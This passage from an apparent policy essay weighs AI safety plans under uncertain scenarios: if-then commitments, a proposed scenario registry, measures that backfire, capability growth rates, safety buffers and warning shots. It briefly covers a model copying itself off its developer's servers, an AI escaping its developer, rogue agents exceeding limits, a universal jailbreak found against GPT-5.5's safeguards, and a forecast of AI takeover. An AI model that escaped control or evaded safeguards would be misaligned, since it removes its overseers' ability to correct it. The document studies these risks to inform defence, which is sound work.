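Planners may struggle to reach even the lower figure. The leading company in Plan C has to know how far ahead it is, but its rivals don't publish everything they have built. If it thinks it has nine months and really has two, a competitor will overtake it during its safety work. Barnett and Scher list how to measure America's lead among their most important open questions. They also don't yet know how a National Project would realise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

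Supporters of scenario planning can reasonably reply that not everyone needs to identify the scenario, because many people are in a position to carry out only one plan. An engineer at an AI company can prepare for Plan D without knowing whether diplomats will succeed with Plan A. Much of the work also overlaps between plans. Barnett and Scher call their scenarios illustrative and expect reality to be a mix of them. They note that preventing the spread of dangerous AI would help both a National Project and a halt.

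Planners can also state in the plan which conditions might change it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a guide for a company in a Plan C situation, recommends accepting some risk of losing control early on to save time for a safer handover later. But it lists cases in which the company might slow down differently, such as having a large lead or finding that its methods for controlling AI systems stop working sooner than expected. To use such a list, the company needs signposts (observable events showing that an assumption is weakening) and must decide in advance what to do when they appear.

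### Letting triggers choose the response

If-then commitments are already at the core of leading AI companies' published safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how they work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the company must strengthen its safeguards, and the policies include promises to halt work or withhold the model if the safeguards aren't ready. The policies also specify who decides and what evidence the company must record.

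Plans tied to triggers are attractive because people can agree on a commitment without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years and someone who expects it in fifty can both accept that a company should act if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Sceptics expect the promise to require nothing of them, which makes it easy to give but also tempting to reinterpret if the trigger is met.

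For a commitment to work, the signal has to come early enough:

time from trigger to danger ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a company tests its models every three months, needs a month to decide and needs a year to secure its servers. Its trigger has to be met at least sixteen months before the danger arrives, since the new ability might appear just after a test. A more sensitive trigger would widen the company's safety buffer, the gap between the capability level that triggers safeguards and the level that is dangerous. But it would also produce more false alarms, which Mengesha warns damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. If the trigger isn't sensitive enough, harm builds up before anyone reacts.

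Actors also have to keep their commitments. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Commitments can also allow exceptions. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy lets the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without them. The clause is open and conditional, as he thinks commitments should be, but it makes everyone's safety depend partly on the least careful company.

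### Filing responses in advance

Mengesha mainly objects that companies write triggers for themselves, one type of hazard at a time, and assume that prevention will work. He gives several cases that the companies' policies don't clearly cover. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. Or a model might copy itself out of a company's servers without being able to improve itself further, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

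In the second case, each organisation's plan could be sensible and the combination could still fail. For example, the developer might expect the cloud company to shut down the rented servers where the copy is running. If the cloud company is waiting for a government order, and the government agency is waiting for a report from the developer, nobody acts.

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run in four steps:

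1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, each with its possible harms.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of infrastructure such as power grids, and government agencies file their responses to each scenario. They state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the responses, looking for gaps, duplication and plans that depend on someone else acting first.
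4. Participants practise, and the panel updates the library after exercises and real incidents.

Access to the plans could be restricted so that rivals and attackers don't learn every detail. Organisations with good plans might receive lighter regulation, government contracts or public computing power. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they failed to act.

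Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know the threshold for disaster, they contribute too little, even if they all want to cooperate. He attributes this to each player's doubt that the others will act, which a registry could reduce. But the threshold in AI remains unknown, and a registry wouldn't change that. International rules on disease outbreaks are a closer precedent, because they oblige governments to report certain events within a fixed time, before anyone is sure how bad the outbreak will be.

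The registry has its own scenario assumptions, and Mengesha names most of them. The panel may fail to imagine the crisis that occurs, companies may file plans they can't or won't carry out, and regulated companies may gain influence over which scenarios the library includes. Participants may also treat a filed plan as enough preparation, which would leave them worse off than if they had known they were unprepared.

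He answers the objection that nobody can enforce the promises by arguing that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, since institutions need practice. The first version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. His argument is convincing for exercises, which can reveal a gap like the one between the developer, the cloud company and the agency even if nobody has promised anything. It is less convincing for costly promises. If a three-month pause would cost a company $2 billion and its bond is $100 million, the company saves money by breaking its promise, unless the damage to its reputation would cost it at least another $1.9 billion.

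### Can camps with different scenarios share a strategy?

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues at RAND (2026) tried to find an aim that people could share whichever scenario they expect. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI, and that each depends on the other. People must be able to live alongside AI systems while keeping real influence over their own future, and rival powers must have security arrangements stable enough to give them time to build such a world.

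Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper for Fudan University under the same title, highlights its emphasis on keeping options open. The United States and China disagree about much, but neither wants to lose the ability to determine its own course. This gives them a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on trust or on a shared estimate of how dangerous AI is.

However, the common ground covers only the aim, not the measures. Barnett and Scher could say that an Off Switch keeps humanity's options open. Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND, could say the same of making AI companies harder to attack, and a supporter of the National Project could argue that America keeps its options open only by winning. Predd and colleagues' two conditions would help negotiators explain what they are trying to protect, but the negotiators would still have to decide which scenario they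 are in before choosing among these measures.

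## When an assumption fails, does the measure become useless or harmful?

Negotiators who choose a measure for a scenario that never arrives may lose only what they spent on it (collapse), or they may make the world more dangerous (reversal). Face masks in a warehouse during a cyberattack are useless but harmless, whereas very strong security can break the standoff in Barnett and Scher's sabotage scenario. Planners should treat these two kinds of measure very differently, even when both promise the same benefit.

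### The arithmetic of a failed assumption

Take two invented measures, each of which costs 2 units and brings 10 if its scenario assumption holds. If the assumption fails, Measure A brings nothing, while Measure B does 10 units of damage. If *p* is the chance that the assumption holds, their expected values are

A: 10*p* − 2

B: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 2 = 20*p* − 12

Under the same break-even test as for the reporting rule, A is worth taking if the assumption is more than 20% likely to hold, and B only if it is more than 60% likely. A planner who puts the chance at about 50% should therefore take A but not B, even though the two measures have the same best result.

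Checking the assumption first is also worth more for B. If the assumption is equally likely to hold or fail, A is worth 3 on average without checking. A planner who checked first and acted only if the assumption held would gain 8 half the time, or 4 on average, so checking adds 1. She would turn B down without checking and get nothing, but with checking she would again average 4, so checking adds 4. Anyone with limited time for checking assumptions should start with the measures that can become harmful when an assumption fails.

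### How a useless measure becomes a harmful one

A measure that seems merely useless when its assumption fails can be closer to harmful if it displaces another measure that would have worked. Karnofsky gives the example of alignment research in an October 2025 interview, excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of recent warnings about AI safety work backfiring. A promising method might draw people away from a different approach. If the method then fails "and the other approach would have worked", he says, the research has done tremendous harm.

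Suppose A replaced a measure that would have brought 3 units, after its own costs, whether or not A's assumption held. When the assumption fails, A is worth −3 before costs and −5 after. When it holds, A's gain after costs falls from 8 to 5. A therefore needs a better than 50% chance of working, up from 20%. If the replaced measure would have helped only when A fails, the required chance is about 38%.

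This displacement can happen without anyone intending it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), mentions the worry that when foreign charities pay for clinics in poor countries, governments there may provide less health care and citizens may stop demanding it. Similarly, if an AI company tests its own models for a government free of charge, officials could have less reason to hire engineers.

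False assurance also does harm because people take more risk when they feel protected. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, makes a version of this argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to release an AI system while safety problems they can easily see remain unsolved, but they may release one without noticing more obscure problems. Solving an obvious problem therefore removes a reason to wait, so the release comes sooner and leaves less time to work on the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on the most obvious problems has low or even negative value.

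His argument also depends on a scenario assumption, that leaders will hold back a system when they can see a problem with it. If they would release it anyway, solving the obvious problem makes the system safer without bringing the release date forward. So the same research could be harmful under cautious leaders and helpful under reckless ones.

False assurance also does more damage the more people trust a measure, because a test can mislead only those who take it seriously. Publicity that improves a measure's reputation without improving the measure therefore makes the damage worse when it fails.

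Lock-in keeps a measure in place after people discover that it is harmful. Suppose B's damage builds up at 1 unit a year for ten years. A government that can repeal B after two years limits the damage to 2 units, so B is worth adopting if its assumption has more than about a 33% chance of holding, instead of 60%. Repeal becomes harder once an agency's budget depends on the measure or a treaty doesn't allow withdrawal. An expiry date helps, but only if somebody notices the harm before the measure comes up for renewal.

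### How five kinds of measure fail

| Measure | Usual failure | Reason | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Collapse | A model is no more dangerous because a test missed something | The developer releases a model that it would otherwise have held back |
| Stockpiles and backups | Collapse | Unused masks or spare servers change few people's behaviour | The stock is dangerous or worth stealing, like a spare copy of a powerful model |
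| A pause by careful developers only | Reversal | Less careful developers take the lead | The careful developers are far enough ahead to resume before anyone passes them |
| Incident reporting | Collapse | If companies don't report, officials know about as much as before | Officials mistake silence for safety, or companies stop looking for faults they would have to report |
| Central shutdown powers | Reversal | The power works for whoever holds it, including a government that abuses it | Several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use it |

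Anthropic argues against pausing alone in its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now warns that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

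Anthropic attributes the policy change to a "collective action problem", in which every developer would be better off if all held back, but none wants to do so alone. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, had rejected that description in July 2025. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that too many companies don't want to slow down at all and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expected progress to slow slightly if everyone who shared his worries left AI development, but thought the result would still be bad on balance. In a collective action problem, a company can usefully offer to pause if the others do, but if Karnofsky is right about the rivals, nobody would accept the offer.

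Anthropic and Karnofsky both have money at stake, and their argument recommends what an ambitious company would want to do anyway. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but there isn't much. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* leaves the worry about slowing only the careful developers out of its main list, calling it "somewhat falsified" now that Anthropic has taken the lead. Anthropic's success suggests that a company can invest in safety and still compete, but we can't infer from it what would happen after a long pause. A short pause is less risky if the company that pauses is ahead, as in Greenblatt's Plan C.

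Barnett and Scher's case for an Off Switch includes the point that being able to halt AI doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Karnofsky disagrees in the interview that *Quotes* reproduces. He says that giving a government the option isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power when the time comes or what they will want. A central shutdown system could also do harm under a well-meaning government, because hackers who took it over could switch off the AI that protects hospitals and power grids. One reader of *A brief list* commented that security software with wide access to other systems has often given attackers a way in.

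### When nobody knows which way the effect points

So far, we have done the arithmetic as if we knew the size and direction of each effect. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers what to do when even the direction is in doubt. He calls an idea a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. His example is a hiker who is carefully working out her route when she discovers that the magnet in her compass has come loose. All her earlier calculations are now worthless, so a small correction won't be enough.

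Crucial considerations can follow one another in opposite directions, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. He takes the question of whether to fund nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine and clean energy.
2. Don't, because someone could use it to build terrible weapons.
3. Fund it after all. Somebody will develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people refrain, irresponsible people will do it.
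4. Don't add funding if the responsible people are already ahead, because going faster leaves less time to prepare for the dangers.
5. Start a huge project at once, because nobody prepares seriously until such a project exists, and one that starts early takes longer to finish.
6. Oppose the funding, because it would be better to have superintelligence first, which could deal with the dangers of nanotechnology.

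Bostrom continues this ladder of arguments and replies, and sees no clear reason to think that it ends where he stops. Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally resembles the argument on the ladder about irresponsible developers. The reply to that argument is that developers who are already ahead gain little safety by going faster. Anyone who relies on Anthropic's case should therefore say how large the careful developers' lead is.

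Bostrom is unsure whether even preventing small disasters helps overall, because a small disaster may lead people to build safeguards against a large one. He advises avoiding hasty steps, especially irreversible ones, and spending more on looking for considerations that everyone has missed. He also suggests changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to justify, since another argument may soon support the opposite conclusion.

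Greaves asks when this kind of doubt should trouble anyone. Helping an old lady across the road could, through an unlikely chain of events, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator. Not helping her could do so just as plausibly, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value calculation. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and thinks they are harmless.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to think one action will have better long-run effects, different reasons to think the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving out bednets against malaria. Bednets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and that it is bad. These side effects could be larger than the benefit charities count.

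Greaves explores modelling this state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the evidence allows any figure from 40% to 80% for the chance that an assumption holds. Measure A is then worth between 2 and 6, so it deserves support whichever figure is right. Measure B is worth between −4 and 4, so the evidence doesn't settle whether it beats doing nothing. A permissive rule allows a planner to take B or leave it, while a strict rule makes both choices wrong. The rule Greaves finds most promising makes it indeterminate whether taking B is permissible, which she thinks best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

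She isn't sure the problem is serious. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without being paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later reply, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Shutdown powers are a clear case of complex cluelessness. Wiblin says in another interview in *Quotes* that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shutdown power would halve that chance but add one percentage point to the chance of an equally bad permanent dictatorship. It would lower the total risk if the chance of losing control were above 2% and raise it if below, and the estimates Wiblin describes fall on both sides of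 2%.

### Are most failures collapses?

The argument that a low-effort measure is worth taking even if it works only occasionally depends on failed measures mostly becoming useless rather than harmful. This has some support, since three of the five kinds of measure above usually fail that way, and a measure that nobody relies on can't do much damage when it fails.

Whether a failed measure is useless (a collapse) or harmful (a reversal) also depends on what it is compared with. A useless stockpile does no harm compared with doing nothing, but it may lead to many more deaths than spending the same money on a vaccine laboratory. Because money and political attention are always limited, many collapses are also small reversals, since the failed measure displaced something more useful.

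Failure can be harmful on average even if most failures are harmless. If nine failures out of ten do nothing and the tenth does 50 units of damage, the average failure does 5 units. With that average, a measure like A would need a 47% chance of working instead of 20%.

Some people in the field are much less confident than the argument for cheap measures requires. In a passage in *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, Karnofsky puts the odds that work on AI safety does more good than harm at worse than 51 to 49. *A brief list* puts the chance at about 60% for the work done so far, with very little confidence in the figure. Karnofsky recommends global poverty to people who want a smaller but robustly positive effect. Greaves's bednets example comes from that same field, so Karnofsky's confidence in it probably comes from counting fewer of the distant effects.

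These odds aren't estimates of how often measures become harmful, and some of the worries behind them resemble Greaves's harmless cases. Karnofsky fears, for instance, that a safety researcher might cause a disaster by annoying one important person. But a researcher might also charm the right person, and there is little reason to expect one more than the other. The risks of displacement and concentrated power are less evenly balanced by opposite effects.

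What is missing is evidence of how people behave once a measure exists. The claim that most failures are collapses would look wrong if researchers found, for example, that

- developers cut back on monitoring after a model passes its tests, by more than the result justifies
- governments that adopt one measure spend less on others that work better
- rivals speed up when a careful developer holds back a model
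- legislatures usually renew emergency powers that have stopped being useful

False assurance would be fairly easy to study experimentally. Researchers could ask several teams to supervise the same AI system, tell half of them that it had passed a safety test, and plant some faults for them to find. If the reassured teams checked less and missed more of the faults, the test result would have done harm where it was supposed to be merely useless.

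## Do AI capabilities grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep up?

Some AI companies assume gradual growth without saying so, but Google DeepMind states the assumption openly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical work. It also lists the beliefs behind the plan, including approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

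Because of this assumption, Google DeepMind prepares for the abilities it can foresee over the next few rounds of growth, rather than trying to build safeguards that would hold against an AI system of any ability. It tests its methods on each new model and corrects mistakes before models get much stronger. If it expects models to become good at hacking, it can improve its detection of misuse beforehand. It can also strengthen the sealed-off computers where it runs models before any model can copy itself out.

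The safeguards clearly depend on capabilities growing gradually. Shah and colleagues think that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very likely have missed a major problem. They also say that the less predictable progress is, the wider safety margins must be, until adequate protection costs more than anyone can pay.

Safeguards can tolerate some surprises if three conditions hold. First, models must not go from failing at a task to doing it reliably in a single step. Second, surprises must be rare enough for the company to deal with each one at reasonable expense. Third, any sudden gain must be limited to a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses would probably still stop it from carrying out a complicated attack.

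### The evidence for continuity

Part of the evidence comes from the history of technology. Shah and colleagues cite a search by Katja Grace and others for cases of extremely rapid progress. Grace's team found several jumps worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but not many given how hard they looked. A plausible reason is that when thousands of people work towards one goal, they divide it into many smaller problems, and anyone who suddenly solves one still has to wait for the others to be solved.

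The rest comes from tests of AI models. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers could predict scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, with an error of up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point from models that used a twentieth of the computing power. Scores on single tasks change more abruptly. But Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and the two they describe each followed an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more.

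This is good evidence that broad averages rise smoothly. It is weaker evidence that companies will act in time, since a company that expects a score of 50% and gets 70% may already have passed the level at which it meant to act. Some researchers argue that most sudden gains disappear under a smoother measure, such as one that gives credit for nearly correct answers. Shah and colleagues are wary of this argument, although it favours their assumption. Completing the whole task is usually what matters, and people may discover the smoother measure only after the jump.

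They also point out that capabilities can jump without a new model. Outsiders might find better supporting software for a model already in wide use, which would give many people abilities that nobody had tested for safety. This happened on a small scale with GPT-4 Turbo in the test on software flaws.

### Smooth growth can still be too fast

Approximate continuity is the assumption that AI capabilities rise smoothly with the research effort behind them. It does not limit how much they can rise in a year. Shah and colleagues leave that pace open on purpose, because they think AI systems might automate AI research. Research effort, and capabilities with it, could then increase sharply within a short time.

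They illustrate this with a standard model of economic growth. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Then

*dA/dt* = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here *k* is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. For example, with invented numbers, if λ exceeds β by 0.5 and the first doubling takes 7 months, the next three take about 5, 3.5 and 2.5 months. The formula gives infinite efficiency by month 24, so something it leaves out would have to slow growth before then. But *A* never jumps relative to research effort.

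Nobody knows whether λ is larger than β. Shah and colleagues cite estimates by Ege Erdil and others, who put the ratio of λ to β at 0.83 in computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimate for other fields was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The formula also leaves out the need for experiments, which makes the predicted progress too fast, and the addition of more computers, which makes it too slow.

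Google DeepMind's answer to fast growth in AI capabilities is to let AI systems do more of the safety work, so that safety research speeds up too. That might work, but the company would then rely on those systems to do the work well and honestly.

Evidence from Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell whether AI progress is smooth relative to inputs. The Indian Express reported that METR was confident that the near-doubling of the company's pace of progress was not caused by faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model). Capabilities therefore sped up relative to training compute. They may still have risen smoothly relative to total research effort, because METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports a different explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where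 he says the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Research effort, the input that METR emphasises, can grow very quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. If research effort can rise that much in a month, the fact that capabilities rise smoothly with it gives little assurance that safeguards will keep up.

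Approximate continuity could also become impossible to disprove, because its supporters can attribute any surprising gain to an input that nobody measured. To prevent this, a developer would have to record the research effort by people and by AI, and predict each new model's scores before seeing them. Outsiders can't yet do this check for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative.

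Someone can reject sudden jumps and still expect AI capabilities to grow too fast for safeguards to keep up. Shah and colleagues cite a 2018 essay in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined the arguments for a sudden jump in capabilities and found them weak. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. This forecast doesn't require capabilities to jump relative to inputs.

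### How a safety buffer fails

A company that waits for a trigger before preparing safeguards needs a safety buffer, a gap between the trigger and the danger long enough to prepare them. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies discussed this gap, while OpenAI's policy and a later version of Anthropic's depended on it without discussing it.

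The gap between the dangerous ability and its precursor may be smaller than the company expected, or one improvement may produce both together. Testing more often helps with a small gap, but not when both abilities appear at once. A company can also use up its buffer without training a bigger model, since better algorithms or supporting software can make a model more capable with the same computing power.

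The effect of speed is easy to calculate if the distance from trigger to danger is expressed in doublings of capability:

margin = (doublings from trigger to danger × time per doubling) − time between tests − time to build safeguards

Suppose two doublings separate the trigger from the danger, the company tests its models every 3 months, and its safeguards take 6 months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test.

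| Time per doubling | Time from trigger to danger | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 5 months to spare |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1 month too late |
| 89 days | About 6 months | About 3 months too late |

The gap and the delays in the table are invented. The doubling times are real estimates by METR and others, but they describe the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which doesn't measure danger. A model might complete a two-day programming task without being able to help anyone make a virus, and a task that takes an expert ten minutes might be enough to steal a password. So the table shows how quickly faster progress uses up a margin, but it can't be used to predict when a real danger will arrive.

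In this example, the company finishes its safeguards just in time if capabilities double every 4.5 months. If they double every 4 months, it could still finish with a month to spare by testing every month. If they double every 89 days, even constant testing would leave it a few days late, so it would have to set a more sensitive trigger or build the safeguards sooner.

Google DeepMind plans to build safeguards sooner by forecasting when a model will reach a threshold and preparing in advance. Starting four months before the trigger would be enough in the 89-day case. Approximate continuity is most useful here, because a fast trend is much less dangerous when people can predict it. However, forecasters largely missed the acceleration of 2026. METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that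 year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems).

### How fast capabilities are doubling

The best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities grow is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

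The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong user, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. For a four-month estimate, that means roughly 3.6 to 4.4 months, and the company in the example would be late at either end. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is about 1.2 doublings. A company that believed it was two doublings from danger might then be less than one away. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

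Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a company had set its trigger at 3 minutes and the danger had begun at 30, it would have had very little warning, even though the horizon had to double more than three times in between.

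METR also began to run out of tasks that were long enough. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI progress claims, objected that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that models had plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80%. Naam puts the model's horizon at four hours by the 80% standard.

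How reliable an AI must be to cause harm depends on the harm. Someone searching for a weakness in a bank's software can let a model try a hundred times and use the one attempt that works. An AI system trying to escape from its developer might be caught at the first mistake, so it would need to be much more reliable.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse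 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update covers only publicly available models, so it can't show how fast unreleased ones are improving.

### Steady progress on a broader index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Data up to September 2026 give almost the same rate, 14 points a year, so progress among publicly known models has been steady since it sped up in 2024.

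Even steady progress on this index is fast. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the time horizon would double every four months. A straight line on Epoch's chart is therefore consistent with the second row of the table, in which the company is a month late. Planners can't conclude from the straight line alone that safeguards have time to catch up.

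The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack, so its results are closer to a real danger. In spring 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model seemed about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, or slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Two companies reached a similar level within a short time. This suggests that the gain came from methods and resources both had rather than from one company's lucky discovery, which fits approximate continuity.

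The tests detected the ability in time, but the safeguards were less convincing. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

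### The case that there is more time

Naam argues that all these tests exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using internal company figures, he estimates that the longest research tasks AI can complete 80% of the time would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores are more than 30 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

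OpenAI reports that its agents improved gradually between March and October 2026. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by task, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing one kind of specialised code. Shah and colleagues hope for this pattern, in which an AI system's weaknesses limit what it can do with its strengths.

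If dangerous acts need as much judgement and persistence as real research, the buffer is longer than test scores suggest. But while growth is exponential, a smaller starting figure adds only limited time. A thirtyfold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Researchers may also give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

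Mythos could have been a single step up or part of a steeper trend. If it was a single step worth one doubling, and capabilities otherwise double every seven months, the company in the example loses seven months once. It goes from 5 months early to 2 months late, then has its old margin again for the next danger. A steeper trend would reduce every later margin. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

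Public and internal progress can differ in this way without contradiction. Public models determine how soon most criminals get a dangerous ability, while internal models determine how soon a company could lose control of its own systems. People may be taking too much reassurance from Epoch's steady line about the risk of losing control.

One trigger, Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research, is already in dispute. The company assessed the danger of AI systems automating AI research in its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. If capabilities double every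 four months, they had almost doubled before the public learned that the threshold might have been crossed.

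## Will danger show itself in warnings that people recognise and can attribute?

If AI capabilities grow gradually, people can learn from weaker dangerous systems, but only if they recognise those systems' failures as warnings. Many safety measures assume that warnings will be legible, meaning that decision-makers can recognise them and trace them to their cause.

For a warning to do any good, five things have to happen in order:

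1. An AI system does something harmful or alarming.
2. Somebody notices.
3. Somebody traces it to an AI system.
4. Decision-makers read it as a sign of wider danger and not as an isolated fault.
5. They change a decision because of it.

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance (an invented figure), the chain succeeds about 33% of the time. Making one step certain raises the overall chance only to about 41%, so better detection achieves little if nobody acts on the findings. The chain also has to finish before the harm becomes irreversible.

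### Measures that wait for a warning

If-then commitments take effect only when a test or an incident shows that a model has met a trigger. Their main attraction is that a company decides beforehand what the trigger means, which avoids most of the argument at step 4. A government can use emergency powers, such as the right to shut down a data centre, only if officials, and perhaps judges and voters, are convinced that AI is the cause.

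Advice on handling incidents also depends on detection. In October 2026, three US security and standards agencies published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own and have gone outside their permitted limits. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Response and recovery can't begin until somebody has detected the agent.

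Some plans need political will, so they depend on danger showing itself publicly, in warnings that people recognise and can attribute to AI. Greenblatt's Plans A and B require governments to do far more than they do now, and some people hope that a "warning shot" will persuade them. The term usually means an AI disaster, or a near miss, that is small enough for society to survive and frightening enough to make it act. By contrast, a company can screen DNA orders without any warning about AI.

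A measure that depends on a warning fails if none comes. Waiting for a warning can also do harm if people put off persuading governments because they expect that governments will be convinced after a disaster.

### The debate over warning shots

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons to expect a warning shot. AI systems have uneven abilities, progress may stall before they become powerful enough to take control, and smaller incidents have already influenced public debate. The essay claims only that the chance is "non-trivial", and it presents warning shots as useful mainly for their political effect. Bostrom similarly suggests that a small disaster may lead people to build safeguards against a large one.

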